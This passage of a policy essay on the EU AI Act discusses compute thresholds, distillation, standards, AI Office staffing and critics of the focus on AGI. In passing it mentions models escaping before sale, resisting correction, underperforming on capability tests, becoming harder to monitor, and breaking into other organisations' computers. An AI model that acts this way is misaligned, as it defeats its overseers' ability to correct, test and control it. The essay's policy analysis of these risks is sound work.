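The law still has a limit from its 2021 design, which followed product-safety law in attaching duties to the sale of a product. A law written to prevent loss of control would probably have imposed duties from training onwards, because a model can escape before anyone has bought it.

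Even such a law would have had limited force outside Europe. The most capable models come mainly from American companies, which train them largely in the United States, and the EU can best pressure these companies by denying them access to its market. It could still make safe training a condition of sale. EU law similarly requires a company that wants to sell a drug in Europe to show that its clinical trials elsewhere met ethical standards equivalent to the EU's. But such a condition would not constrain a company that never intended to sell the model.

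### Computation in place of capability

The Commission's 2021 proposal set no computation threshold. Negotiators chose the figure of 10^25 operations in 2023, so this limit does not come from that proposal. Meyers and colleagues describe two similar thresholds that the Commission later added in guidelines. A model that can generate text is probably a general-purpose model if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it. A firm that modifies someone else's model probably becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

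For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly ten times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The firm in Ghent could fine-tune the model on every job application in Belgium without coming near that figure. This is sensible for a CV screener, but removing a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks also takes only a little fine-tuning and would stay just as far below the figure.

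In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed recent gains in capability mainly to better algorithms.

Those models still fall under the strictest duties, because the threshold is a tenth of Kaplan's figure and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is well above it. But the negotiators also discussed a threshold of 10^26. If they had chosen it, the law would not have presumed systemic risk for most of the models that one of the leading companies released in 2026, and the Commission would have had to designate them one by one.

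The margin will also shrink. Suppose developers need 9 × 10^25 operations to reach today's capabilities, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. They would need 3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after two. In the third year, a company could build an equally capable model well below the threshold and would not have to notify the Commission unless the model qualified for another reason.

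Developers can get there sooner by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. Meyers and colleagues think the smaller model is likely to inherit the larger one's risks. Under the guidelines, if the original provider does the distilling, both count as the same model and the duties continue. If another company does it, the duties do not continue, although the smaller model may be just as dangerous.

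Defenders of the threshold argue, as Meyers and colleagues report, that more computation has generally meant more capability and that outsiders can verify how much was used. They treat the threshold as a way to select models that deserve a closer look, and do not claim that it measures danger. Capability tests have a practical weakness, because a company that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to do badly on them.

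Meyers and colleagues would prefer the AI Office to rely less on computation as it gains experience. They suggest the number of users as another simple measure, since risk grows with the number of people exposed. This measure suits the mushroom advice better than the phishing attack, which needs only one user, and it would miss unreleased models entirely.

Any law that spares small developers needs some test of this kind, and every simple test will misclassify some models. The Commission can at least correct this one by changing the threshold or designating models below it.

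### Standards and authorities for products

In EU product law, lawmakers set general requirements and standards organisations work out the technical details. A manufacturer that follows the standard can assume it complies. The Commission adopted this method for high-risk AI in 2021, and the late standards are one reason the high-risk duties still do not apply.

The method works best when people already agree on what a safe product is. A committee can settle how to compare a CV screener's scores for men and women, but would find it much harder to write a test for whether a model will resist correction, because researchers don't agree on how to measure that. The Code therefore uses more flexible wording. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", so their duties can change as research advances. This also leaves more room for argument about whether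 a company has done enough.

National authorities were the other cause of delay. 高, citing a briefing by Parliament's researchers, reports that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their single contact point, though the deadline was August 2025. Authorities this late in preparing to oversee CV-screening software would be poorly placed to supervise a model that might help someone make a weapon.

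Lawmakers did not leave large-scale risk to the institutions of the 2021 design. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission has also announced a panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement and a tool through which employees can report violations confidentially (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted rules on 20 July 2026 on how it will evaluate models, including how it obtains access to them.

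But the new institution is small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In the omnibus, Parliament and the Council promised the Office "adequate resources", but made this subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

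With so few people, the Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to the EU's heads of government. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute).

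The Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic show that it has to rely on the companies for information about incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The law's reliance on standards and national authorities clearly comes from the 2021 design, but it now mainly weakens protection for job applicants, patients and others whom the Commission originally wanted to protect. The AI Office's shortage of experts would arise under any law, because a public body that wants to test the most capable models has to hire from the same small group of people as the companies that build them.

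### The case against more attention to general AI

Some critics think the EU should worry less about the subjects the 2021 proposal left out. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out this view in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which had published the English version of *No red lines*, the article on the expert group's guidelines. They write that they take long-term risks seriously and that highly capable models need urgent governance, but they object to debates that focus mostly on artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

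They argue that people who treat such AI as inevitable no longer ask which systems a society wants, only how to make the coming ones safe. They also criticise the arithmetic behind the concern. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live gives a result that outweighs any violation of rights today, but the 1% is an opinion rather than a rate measured from past cases.

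Such calculations may also favour disasters with a short and simple cause. Loi and colleagues describe a longer route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against a serious threat. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, and think it receives far less attention. They add that companies can easily talk about extinction because doing so does not threaten their present business the way responsibility for discrimination would.

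Parts of the current law seem to support them. Signatories of the Code must always assess loss of control, but discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks. And the AI Office can already question a company about a model that might escape, while a rejected job applicant has to wait until at least December 2027 for the rules on CV screeners. (The applicant can still rely on older laws against discrimination.)

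The EU's history suggests that concern about superintelligence did not delay its AI rules. From 2018 to 2021, officials gave artificial general intelligence almost no attention and concentrated on rights and product safety, yet the rules they designed are the ones that are late. Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay, and none of them concerned superintelligence. The duties on models, such as a provider's duty to test whether its model can help with a cyberattack, do not depend on calculations about future generations either.

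Loi and colleagues also published their paper in September 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Models that break into other organisations' computers are a present harm with identifiable victims, and accountability for that harm is much like the accountability AlgorithmWatch demands for biased software. Documentation, incident reports and independent tests serve both purposes.

Their argument is most convincing on the shortage of officials. The AI Office now also enforces the bans and labelling rules for systems that companies build on their own models, so experts who work on loss of control have less time for manipulative chatbots. A larger staff would ease that conflict, and so would national authorities that were ready to do their share of the enforcement.
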